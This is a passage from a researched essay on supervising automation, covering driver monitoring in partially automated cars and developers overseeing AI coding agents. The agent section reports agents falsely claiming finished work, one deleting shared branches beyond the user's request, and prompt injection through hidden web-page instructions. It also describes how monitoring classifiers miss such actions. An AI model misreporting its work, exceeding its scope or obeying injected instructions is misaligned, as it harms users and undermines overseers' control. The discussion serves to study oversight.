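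Drivers may prefer a design that changes their behaviour less. In a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's collection, Dick de Waard and Karel Brookhuis describe tests of devices that told drivers when they were breaking the speed limit. Only 40% of drivers found spoken messages acceptable, while more than 80% accepted a display that changed colour with their speed. But the system with the display reduced speeding less than an earlier one with only spoken messages. Some drivers played with the display or deliberately kept to the amber zone just above the limit. The reductions were measured in separate experiments, so the difference between them may also have other causes.

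Acceptance still matters for safety because a system can't protect anyone while it is switched off. Which?'s *Is technology ruining new cars?* reports that 46% of drivers surveyed turned off speed assistance at least some of the time. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that 56% of truck drivers surveyed turned off lane keeping. If such drivers leave a useful system on because it has a gentle override, the override can make them safer even if every use of it is a mistake.

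Sharing the steering may also keep drivers physically ready. Mueller and colleagues cite research in which people steered sooner and made smaller corrections when their hands were already on the wheel. But the crashes on the Swedish test track showed that holding the wheel does not help a driver who waits for the car to act.

Making it easier to intervene can also lead to more unnecessary interventions. In the Kentucky simulator, Li and colleagues counted traffic conflicts, such as near-collisions. Takeovers requested by the car were followed by 31% to 48% fewer conflicts than unrequested takeovers or failures to respond to a request. Taking over without a request was about as risky as ignoring one. But drivers may have taken over unprompted mainly when the traffic was already difficult, in which case the takeovers did not cause all of the extra conflicts.

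An override can also give drivers and regulators false reassurance. De Waard and Brookhuis report that most drivers dislike giving up control to an automated system. They also describe a simulator test of an automated highway, in which drivers could take over by pressing the brake. When another vehicle merged extremely close in front, the car did not detect it or sound a warning. Half the drivers did not respond, and another 14% responded very late. Many said afterwards that they were surprised the system had not reacted.

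In a real crash of this kind, investigators would find a working brake pedal and a driver who had not pressed it. The manufacturer could then argue that the driver had the means to prevent the crash. The criminal case after the Tempe crash likewise dealt only with the operator. Yet only about a third of the drivers in the simulator responded without a long delay. If most people would fail in the same position, blaming the driver does little to prevent future crashes.

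## Designing systems that people can supervise

If most people in the driver's situation would miss a hazard, changing the situation will probably prevent more crashes than blaming the driver. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation*, sorted the possible changes into six groups and counted how many influential studies of automation recommended each.

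| What the designer does | Example | Studies recommending it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids the supervisory role | Sell no partial automation | Under about 5% |
| Reduces the time or scope of supervision | Hand the steering back every few minutes | About 50% |
| Changes how the role feels | Let the driver steer, with automation as a backup | Under about 20% |
| Trains, selects or rewards supervisors | Award points for attentive driving | About 50% |
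| Supports the supervisor's understanding | Show what the car has detected | About 70% or more |
| Makes use of the task and surroundings | Ask for more attention near roadworks | About 70% or more |

The percentages reflect researchers' recommendations and do not measure how well each option works. People who study how to keep supervisors alert are also unlikely to recommend having no supervisor, so the low figure in the top row is weak evidence against that option.

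### Displays that show effort and margins

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued in 1990 that automation caused problems because it gave too little feedback, not because there was too much of it. A copilot who had to turn the wheel further and further to keep an aircraft level would tell the captain, but an autopilot would make the same corrections silently until it reached its limit. This happened in 1985 on a China Airlines 747, which fell 30,000 feet after an engine lost power. Norman wanted automation to give continuous, informal feedback, as colleagues do.

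In the water tank, the useful information is how hard the controller is working. Suppose the inlet valve is normally 40% open, and a growing leak makes the controller open it by another percentage point every minute. The level stays at two metres for an hour and then falls. A display could instead show the time left before the controller runs out of room:

$$t = \frac{100 - u}{r}$$

where $u$ is the valve opening in per cent and $r$ is how fast it is increasing, in percentage points per minute. After ten minutes the valve is 50% open and the display shows 50 minutes left, while the level gauge still looks normal. The estimate is too optimistic if the leak suddenly widens, and the operator still has to look at it.

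Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee tested a display of this kind for adaptive cruise control in a 2007 simulator study. A changing shape showed the gap to the car ahead and how fast it was closing. When the car ahead braked harder than the cruise control could, drivers with the display responded faster and more consistently, and none of them crashed. But a display can show only the margins that the automation can measure, so if the sensors have not recognised a stationary car, the display shows an empty lane.

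Cabrall and colleagues describe work by Beggiato and others in which drivers supervising automation wanted to know what the system was doing, while those driving by hand mostly wanted information about the driving task. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 experiments on automation that changes how much it does, and reports that people's trust was better calibrated when the interface showed who was in control and why. This result comes partly from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways, so it is weaker evidence than a direct test of one display.

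Norman later made an almost opposite suggestion. According to Cabrall and colleagues, he proposed in 2007 that a car could control itself precisely while feeling loose and wobbly to the driver, who would then pay more attention. He drew on the work of the traffic designer Hans Monderman, who removed markings and rules from streets so that people would look out for each other. The complacency experiment gives the idea some support, since people caught far more failures when the automation's reliability varied. But drivers couldn't tell a staged wobble from a real fault, so some would override a car that was steering correctly and others would learn to ignore wobbles.

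### Handing work back

Automation can also return a task to the operator from time to time. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, described by Cabrall and colleagues, people monitored a system better after temporarily controlling it themselves. Doing the task presumably refreshed their knowledge of it and gave them a reason to look at the display.

The timing of handovers between a person and an automated system affects how well the person performs. Scallen and colleagues switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with shorter cycles but worked harder, and the researchers concluded that very short cycles disrupt people who have several tasks. In a driving simulator, Merat and colleagues (2014) compared handovers on a fixed schedule with handovers triggered when the driver had looked away for too long. Drivers controlled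 the car better after the scheduled handovers. One likely reason is that they could prepare for these, whereas the other rule gave control to people who weren't looking at the road.

It also matters which part of the task switches between the operator and the automation. In *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002) applied adaptive automation to one stage of a simulated air traffic control task at a time. The student participants adapted better when the automation switched on and off for gathering information or carrying out actions than for analysis or decisions. The meta-analysis of 18 experiments suggested that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing actions. A designer could act on both findings by always leaving decisions to the operator and switching the automation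 on and off only for gathering information or carrying out actions.

Johnson's meta-analysis found moderate benefits from adaptive automation, with standardised differences of about 0.35 for task performance, 0.30 for awareness and handling of failures, and 0.50 for lower workload. However, the comparison groups included people with fixed automation as well as people with none, and almost any help reduces workload compared with working by hand. The three confidence intervals have the same width, so the figures are probably rounded.

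In these experiments, automation that responded to the operator's state gave the largest gains, and automation that responded to poor performance gave the smallest. Johnson cites work in which performance-based switching made people more tired and anxious, perhaps because they felt the machine was correcting them.

To respond to an operator's state, a system has to measure it. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, recorded brain activity, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance in 31 people during a flight simulation. They paused the simulation at intervals to ask participants what was happening, then tried to predict their scores from the signals. In data it had not been fitted to, the model accounted for 36% of the variance in overall awareness and none of the variance in comprehension. The typical error in predicting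 overall awareness was therefore only about 20% smaller than it would be from always predicting the average.

Even if a system could measure an operator's awareness perfectly, its designers would still have to decide how it should respond. Smith and colleagues point out that a system might give a slightly inattentive operator more to do, but take work away from one whose awareness had become critically low. With a noisy measurement, the system could easily choose the wrong response.

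### Regular manual practice

Practice is the obvious remedy for fading skills, but there is little evidence on how much people need. None of the experiments in Johnson's meta-analysis measured long-term retention, and only two tested manual performance after people had worked with adaptive automation. One found no difference from fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline.

The FAA has encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. The tests in the Boeing 747 simulator suggest that pilots need to practise both steering by hand and navigating without the map display. Pilots can also use a simulator to practise handling failures that are too dangerous to stage in flight, but few car owners will ever use one.

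Software can add staged failures to work that consists of checking images or readings. Airport X-ray systems do this by inserting pictures of weapons into images of real luggage. In the earlier alarm example, 100 of 100,000 checks involved a failure, and 9% of alarms were real. If staged failures replaced 900 of the normal checks, about half the alarms would signal a real or staged failure. But only 5% of all alarms would involve a real one, so an operator who could recognise the staged failures would have even less reason to respond to the rest. Some failures also can't be staged safely, such as a stationary lorry on a public motorway.

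### Cameras and attention reminders

Carmakers mostly rely on reminders. Cabrall and colleagues used owners' videos from about 2017 to measure the timing of Tesla's warnings to drivers whose hands seemed to be off the wheel.

| Time after the first message | What the car did |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" |
| 2 seconds | Flashed the edge of the display, faster and faster |
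| 15 seconds | Beeped twice |
| 25 seconds | Gave two pairs of beeps |
| 30 seconds | Beeped continuously, began to slow down and blocked automatic steering for the rest of the drive |
| 37 seconds | Switched on the hazard lights |

At 70 mph (113 km/h), a car travels more than 900 metres in the 30 seconds before it begins to slow down. Most systems at that time checked for force on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply without looking up and some owners have applied with a weight. Of the makers that Cabrall and colleagues examined, only General Motors used a camera that faced the driver.

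A 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 14 people who drove a Tesla for a month. In about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, they received 3,858 attention warnings. They usually responded within a few seconds by nudging the wheel, and the warnings escalated less often after the first week. But as the drivers learned the pattern, they spent more time on other activities around the warnings and took their hands off the wheel again sooner. About half the warnings went to people who already had a hand on the wheel. The warnings changed how drivers handled the wheel but did not necessarily make them more attentive. The same year, the IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems and judged 11 poor.

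A camera check is harder to pass, but its rules can have gaps too. On 24 February 2024, a Ford in hands-free mode hit a stationary car on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph, and the other driver died. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) explains that the Ford warned its driver only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and that any glance at the road, however brief, restarted the count.

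The table shows the driver's last five seconds. The last column shows a hypothetical alternative timer that counts up while the driver looks away and back down at the same rate while they look at the road.

| Where the driver looked | For how long | Ford's timer afterwards | Timer that counts back down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Console screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0 s | 1.0 s |
| Console screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s | 2.6 s |
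| Road | 0.4 s | 0 s | 2.2 s |
| Console screen | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 3.2 s |
| Road | 0.2 s | 0 s | 3.0 s |

Under Ford's rule, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance up for 0.2 seconds, spending 96% of the time looking elsewhere, and never get a warning. With the alternative timer, a driver who kept repeating the San Antonio pattern would get a warning after 7.8 seconds. The timer would have helped in San Antonio only if the driver had started that pattern some seconds earlier.

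A week later, another Ford in hands-free mode killed two people in Philadelphia. Its driver was impaired by alcohol, probably using a phone, and travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. The NTSB found that the camera could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight. It recommended that Ford correct this and make the system add up short glances away from the road. But a camera cannot detect what a driver expects, and nearly all the drivers who hit the obstacle on the Swedish test track had been looking at the road.

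UN Regulation 171 requires partially automated cars to monitor the driver's hands and gaze. When a driver looks away for about five seconds, the car must prompt them to look back at the road. If they don't respond, it must escalate its warnings and eventually stop. It must also keep a persistently inattentive driver from using the system for the rest of the drive. Ford's limit is also five seconds, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how long a driver has to look at the road before the count restarts.

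### Investigations in the United States

The United States has no comparable standard. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, has mostly acted after crashes, through investigations and recalls. It spent nearly three years investigating Tesla's Autopilot and analysed 956 crashes, as Quartz reported. In its closing document, NHTSA concluded that the car's "weak driver engagement system" did not suit how freely drivers could use Autopilot. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role.

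In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to strengthen the software's checks on drivers' attention. A few months later, NHTSA began reviewing whether the recall had worked, because cars with the new software had crashed and the agency's early tests had raised concerns, according to the Sun Journal.

Two later investigations concern Full Self-Driving. One, opened in October 2025, covers about 2.9 million cars and traffic violations such as running red lights. NHTSA listed 58 incidents at the start, including 14 crashes. The other concerns fog, glare and other poor visibility. NHTSA upgraded it on 18 March 2026 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026), after counting nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA (2026) plans to examine how well the system detects that its view has deteriorated and how it alerts the driver. Even with good driver reminders, the system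 can't warn of a deteriorated view that it hasn't detected.

On 10 September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the government to act on Tesla drivers who fall asleep. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that he cited an NBC News count of 43 videos that appeared to show drivers asleep, 17 of them from 2026. He asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera covered, or with drivers using hats or sunglasses to interfere with it. The videos are good evidence that the safeguards can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

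Eleven days later, NHTSA opened an investigation into Comma.ai, whose device adds automatic steering and speed control to existing cars. The device works with more than 350 models (TechRadar, *Comma’s self-driving car kit faces federal probe*). The investigation covers about 30,000 devices and five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). Two of the crashes killed three people, and 11 others were injured. The agency has confirmed that the system was on in several of the crashes, but has not yet determined whether a defect caused them. NHTSA quoted Comma's promise of "hands free driving for the car you already have", but the company's small print tells drivers to stay alert and ready to take over.

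Comma's device watches the driver with a camera, but its software is open source, so anyone can modify it. In one of the fatal crashes, a Toyota running a modified version hit an empty police car that had its warning lights on, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. A regulator that approves a monitoring system also has to consider whether owners can replace it.

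Crash counts are a poor way to compare these designs because manufacturers differ in how they learn of crashes. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents with partial automation to NHTSA, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported about 30. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while Ford learned of its two fatal crashes from a message-board post and a question from the NTSB. The NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require automatic crash notification and effective driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation.

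### Removing the supervisor

Cabrall and colleagues' most radical option is to have no supervisor. They cite Banks and colleagues, who filmed people using Tesla's Autopilot on the road and saw signs of complacency and excessive trust. Banks and colleagues concluded that a person should either have no part in the driving or be the driver, with help on steering or speed but not both.

A designer can keep the person driving and use automation as a backup. In a 2016 simulator study by Janssen, which Cabrall and colleagues describe, drivers kept their lane better and accepted the system more readily with this arrangement than when control switched back and forth between driver and automation. But this design gives up most of the convenience that makes people buy partial automation.

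Passengers in driverless taxis can ask to stop but do not have to watch the road. Waymo, the largest US operator, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November. This is strong evidence that a car can do without a supervisor on the roads where Waymo operates, but it doesn't show that a less capable system would be safer without one. In 2026 NHTSA began investigating the competence of another developer's system, Avride's, at basic skills such as changing lanes, after 16 crashes with the system on.

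Waymo has had more difficulty on freeways. On 11 November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. An attentive driver would probably have understood what the patrol cars were doing. Cars with the same software can also make the same mistake on the same day, which separate human drivers are much less likely to do.

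When a Waymo car is uncertain what to do, it sends a question to remote staff. They answer it and may suggest a path around an obstruction, but the car does the driving. Because the car requests help, the staff avoid the worst part of supervision, which is watching for rare failures.

The difficulty comes when many cars need help at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars sends staff one request every ten hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. On average, fewer than two people are busy. If a power cut makes every car send a request every 20 minutes, the fleet needs at least 50 people. Something like this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights, requests to Waymo's staff piled up, and some of the waiting cars blocked traffic.

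### Matching the remedy to the job

The right remedy depends on how much time the operator has, how serious the consequences of stopping are, how often the automation fails and how much training the operator gets.

| Job | Time to respond | Stopping | Failures | Training | Most suitable remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant with slow faults | Minutes or hours | Expensive but possible | Rare | Extensive | Displays of effort and margins, staged failures, simulator practice |
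| Airliner in cruise | Seconds to minutes | Impossible | Very rare | Extensive | Clear explanations of failures, regular practice, decisions left with the crew |
| Partial automation on a motorway | Often under three seconds | Dangerous in a live lane | Rare, but concentrated in certain situations | Almost none | Strict monitoring, emergency braking, limits on where and how fast the system runs |
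| Driverless taxi in a city | Often none for remote staff | Usually cheap | Must be very rare | Staff only | A car that can stop safely, and enough staff for a sudden peak |

Supervising a partly automated car is the hardest of these jobs to fix. A reminder that takes five seconds to appear will usually come too late for a hazard that leaves three seconds to respond, though it may make the driver look up more often during the rest of the trip. Some drivers never get any practice, and a display can't show a hazard that the car has missed.

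Designers can, however, keep a system out of situations that require a perfect supervisor. Above 65 mph, the cruise control in the two Fords would not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. The owner's manual omitted this limitation, and hands-free mode worked up to 80 mph. The NTSB has asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that tie the maximum speed of such systems to what they can handle. In these Fords, limiting hands-free driving to 65 mph would have kept it out of the speed range where the cruise control had this limitation, without requiring anything more of the driver.

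## Supervising AI agents

The designers of a car can restrict it to motorways and a top speed. Such limits are harder to set for an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal that a person has set in ordinary words. Most of the evidence on supervising agents comes from software developers, who adopted them early. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, though the second survey was smaller. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports that its users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. They write less code themselves and spend more of the day giving instructions and checking the results.

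### One session with a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug that makes an online shop charge some customers twice. The agent works by making tool calls, in which the language model has ordinary software read a file, change it or run a command.

| Stage | What happens | Monitor | Interrupt | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The developer describes the fault and sets what the agent may do without asking | Nothing to watch yet | Not needed | Rewrite the request |
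| Plan | The agent lists the steps it will take | Read the plan | Reject or change it | Nothing to undo yet |
| Tool calls | The agent reads files, edits the payment code and runs tests | Follow the text on the screen | Stop the agent | Restore the earlier files |
| Approval prompt | The agent asks to run a command that deletes duplicate charges from the database | Read the command | Refuse | Only from a backup |
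| Result | The agent summarises its work and shows the new code | Read the code and test it | Too late | Discard the code, but effects elsewhere remain |

Version control software stores every earlier version of the code, so most edits are easy to reverse. It can't restore a deleted customer record or recall a file that the agent has sent to an outside website. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same program. The agent began deleting branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A clearer instruction would have prevented the mistake, and an approval prompt would have been the last chance to stop it.

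According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers begin overseeing an agent while they configure it and plan the work, and they improvise and adjust their methods as they go.

### What carries over from aircraft and cars

A user who has seen an agent do forty tasks well has the same reason to stop monitoring it as a driver whose car has stayed in its lane for 300 trips. The user can also be as unaware of an error as the *Royal Majesty*'s officers were.

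AI agents produce an amount of material that is new to supervisory control. A pilot has to choose which display to look at but can read all of them, whereas an agent can produce text faster than its supervisor can read it. If an agent makes 200 tool calls in an hour and each produces 300 words of commands, code and messages, reading all of it at 250 words a minute would take four hours. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write.

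No one can list an agent's modes the way a designer can list those of a cruise control. Claude Code has a few permission modes, but what the agent does within each one depends on the request, the files and whatever else it has read. A web page can contain hidden instructions that make the agent act for an attacker, which programmers call prompt injection. Simon Willison, who writes about AI tools, worries more about this than about accidental damage.

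An agent also reports on its own work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. A broken gauge can also mislead an operator, but an agent can support a false report with a fluent explanation. The developer has to compare the agent's summary with the code, the tests and the record of its actions, but only 20% of respondents said they logged or audited those actions.

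A driver may have only seconds to act, but a developer supervising an agent can take time to reread a command or ask what it does, because waiting for approval usually only delays the work. Some decisions are more urgent, such as when an agent has moved half the records from one database to another. People tend to make approval decisions quickly even though most don't have to be quick.

### Approving almost everything

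Claude Code originally asked for approval before every command or file change unless the user had told it not to. Anthropic's earlier count found that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. The company attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve after answering many prompts.

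A high approval rate alone can't establish that users are reviewing carelessly. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only dangerous commands will approve 99.9% of all commands. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests they do read some things, but a person might also want more things done differently in a plan than in a single command.

To test attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers to work with the agent on a coding task. During each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Anthropic also tested the same commands in auto mode, where a second AI model, the classifier, checks actions instead of the user. The company published the totals and the two kinds of disagreement between the testers and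 the classifier, and the remaining cells can be calculated from those figures.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89%. If either could have stopped a command, the total stopped would have been 943, about half a percentage point more than with auto mode alone. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked, presumably because some dangerous commands are hard for both to detect.

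Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like a vigilance decrement, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it placed the dangerous prompts at random, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. Testers also had no project of their own at risk in the test environment, so developers protecting their own database might refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. Anthropic was also testing a feature it wanted to introduce.

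Anthropic's earlier figures for the classifier were worse. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. A request to tidy up some code, for instance, doesn't authorise overwriting the shared history of changes. An attentive user has a real advantage in judging what a request authorises, because they know what they meant by it.

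In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. This moves the user from in the loop to on the loop, because most actions now go ahead without the user's approval. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way, and the user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In the earlier test the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Most of these false alarms now never reach the user, so the user has less reason to learn to ignore them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

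### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

By June 2026, many users had stopped approving each action individually. About half of those who ran Claude Code from a command line had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts turned off.

People let AI agents act without approval more often as they gain experience. In an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users did so in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *Measuring agent autonomy*, jc-aiwiki's summary of the same study, reports a figure of over 40% for people with 750 sessions or more. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

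Experienced users seem to watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong, which may be a better use of attention than reading every command. But the figures don't measure whether these users interrupt at the right moments, and they may also give the agent harder tasks that go wrong more often. Part of the rise in automatic approval may also come from users setting up the product the way they like it, according to a passage by Anthropic reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

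The 203 developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues reported dividing their attention similarly. Their most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Often approving internet access this way was enough to be counted. Of all respondents, 21% often let the agent read passwords and other sensitive files without a close look.

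Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the remaining prompts. Half the respondents said that agents reduced their workload but that at least five of ten supervisory activities were very demanding. The respondents were volunteers reporting their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

### Do reviewers catch planted errors?

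Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each do six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it visibly failed the supplied tests and included a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement but passed the tests. The instructions warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

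Participants readily dealt with the visible failures, but fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43 tasks, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. People spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they fixed the defect, but some of the extra time went into repairing the code.

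A visible failure made participants more careful, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. The overall fix rate rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three programs had performed. Regular feedback on missed defects might therefore help reviewers more than occasional visible failures.

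Developers also delegate some of their supervisory work to other agents, review most of all, according to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026). Some kept part of the review so that they would still understand the program. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,800 code changes with known bugs. The best one reported 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before the code went into the main program, and 64.2% of those that people found only later. Bugs that human reviewers miss are apparently harder for AI reviewers to find too. The test can't include bugs that nobody ever found, so the true share that AI reviewers miss may be higher.

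### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people get worse at supervising AI agents by doing it. An agent can cause irreversible harm partway through a task, so somebody has to judge its actions while it runs. Supervisors therefore need to pay attention, keep track of the work and be skilled in the task itself, but they practise these abilities less when they leave the work to AI. This is Bainbridge's irony applied to agents.

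AI agents differ from a water tank in that developers train and evaluate the underlying models partly on users' approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents whose plans are easy to skim, and users will then check even less. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as a possibility but don't measure it.

Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on other people's research. It cites studies of fading skills and weaker critical thinking among AI users, developers' accounts of losing touch with their code, brain recordings that showed reduced connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and evidence that users prefer models that flatter them. Much of this evidence concerns people who used AI to do a task rather than supervise an agent, and brain recordings don't measure whether someone can catch an error. The colonoscopy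 study gives the claim some support, but it couldn't establish that the doctors had lost any skill. Researchers would have to test the same supervisors before and after months in the job to confirm the claim, and Mitchell and colleagues offer no such test.

The newer experiments support parts of the argument. Anthropic's testers did worse after many prompts, but they might recover after a break, so this isn't evidence of lasting decline. The Python experiment supports the premise that supervisors need skill in the task. It showed no sign that people who used agents more had become worse at catching defects, but 36 participants are too few to rule out such a decline.

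Mitchell and colleagues reply to three opposing views, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. Agents do differ from search engines in this way, but people are adapting to some extent, since experienced users interrupt agents more often. It is not yet known whether they interrupt well enough.

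Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and activity logs are necessary, but dispute the view that they will solve the problem. They point out that tired people don't read them and that a wrong explanation can increase misplaced trust. This argument is convincing, but it applies less to tools such as auto mode, which relieve the person of a check altogether. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't need human judgement.

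The third view is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems are aligned, meaning that they reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues object that this view relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on the preferences of inattentive users could make matters worse. They also argue that no agent can suit every user, because users' needs conflict.

Several of their remedies resemble those for industrial plants and cockpits, including regular work without AI, rotation between tasks and deliberately inserted errors. Because an agent can wait, a user could also write down their own decision before seeing the agent's, or review a group of related actions together instead of answering a prompt for each. Employers could measure whether people spend less time on each review as the day goes on, though Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace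 surveillance.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

European law will require some of this support. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the system must enable the overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

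- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, or over-reliance on the system
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police and border control.

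The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

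Many agents will fall outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act has no separate category for agents, so the high-risk rules cover an agent only if it qualifies as a high-risk system. An agent that screens job applicants would probably qualify, but one that repairs a shop's payment code probably would not.

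The duty concerning automation bias is the weakest item on the list, because knowing about a risk doesn't necessarily make people careful. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, though awareness presumably doesn't cause carelessness. Article 14 also requires effective oversight, which is more than awareness, but it doesn't specify how many errors an overseer should catch.

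### A person in the loop without control

The phrase "human in the loop" can make oversight sound more effective than it is. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares its use to greenwashing, in which companies make their products sound kinder to the environment than they are. The paper objects that the phrase covers both keeping a person informed and giving that person control over the outcome.

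Such language can have legal consequences. Wilson and colleagues note that some protections in EU data law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a nominal reviewer. They also cite Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight lets government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, however, human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains in *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*.

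Adding a person doesn't reliably improve decisions. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was clearest in decision tasks and when the AI alone was better than the person. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was the better of the two.

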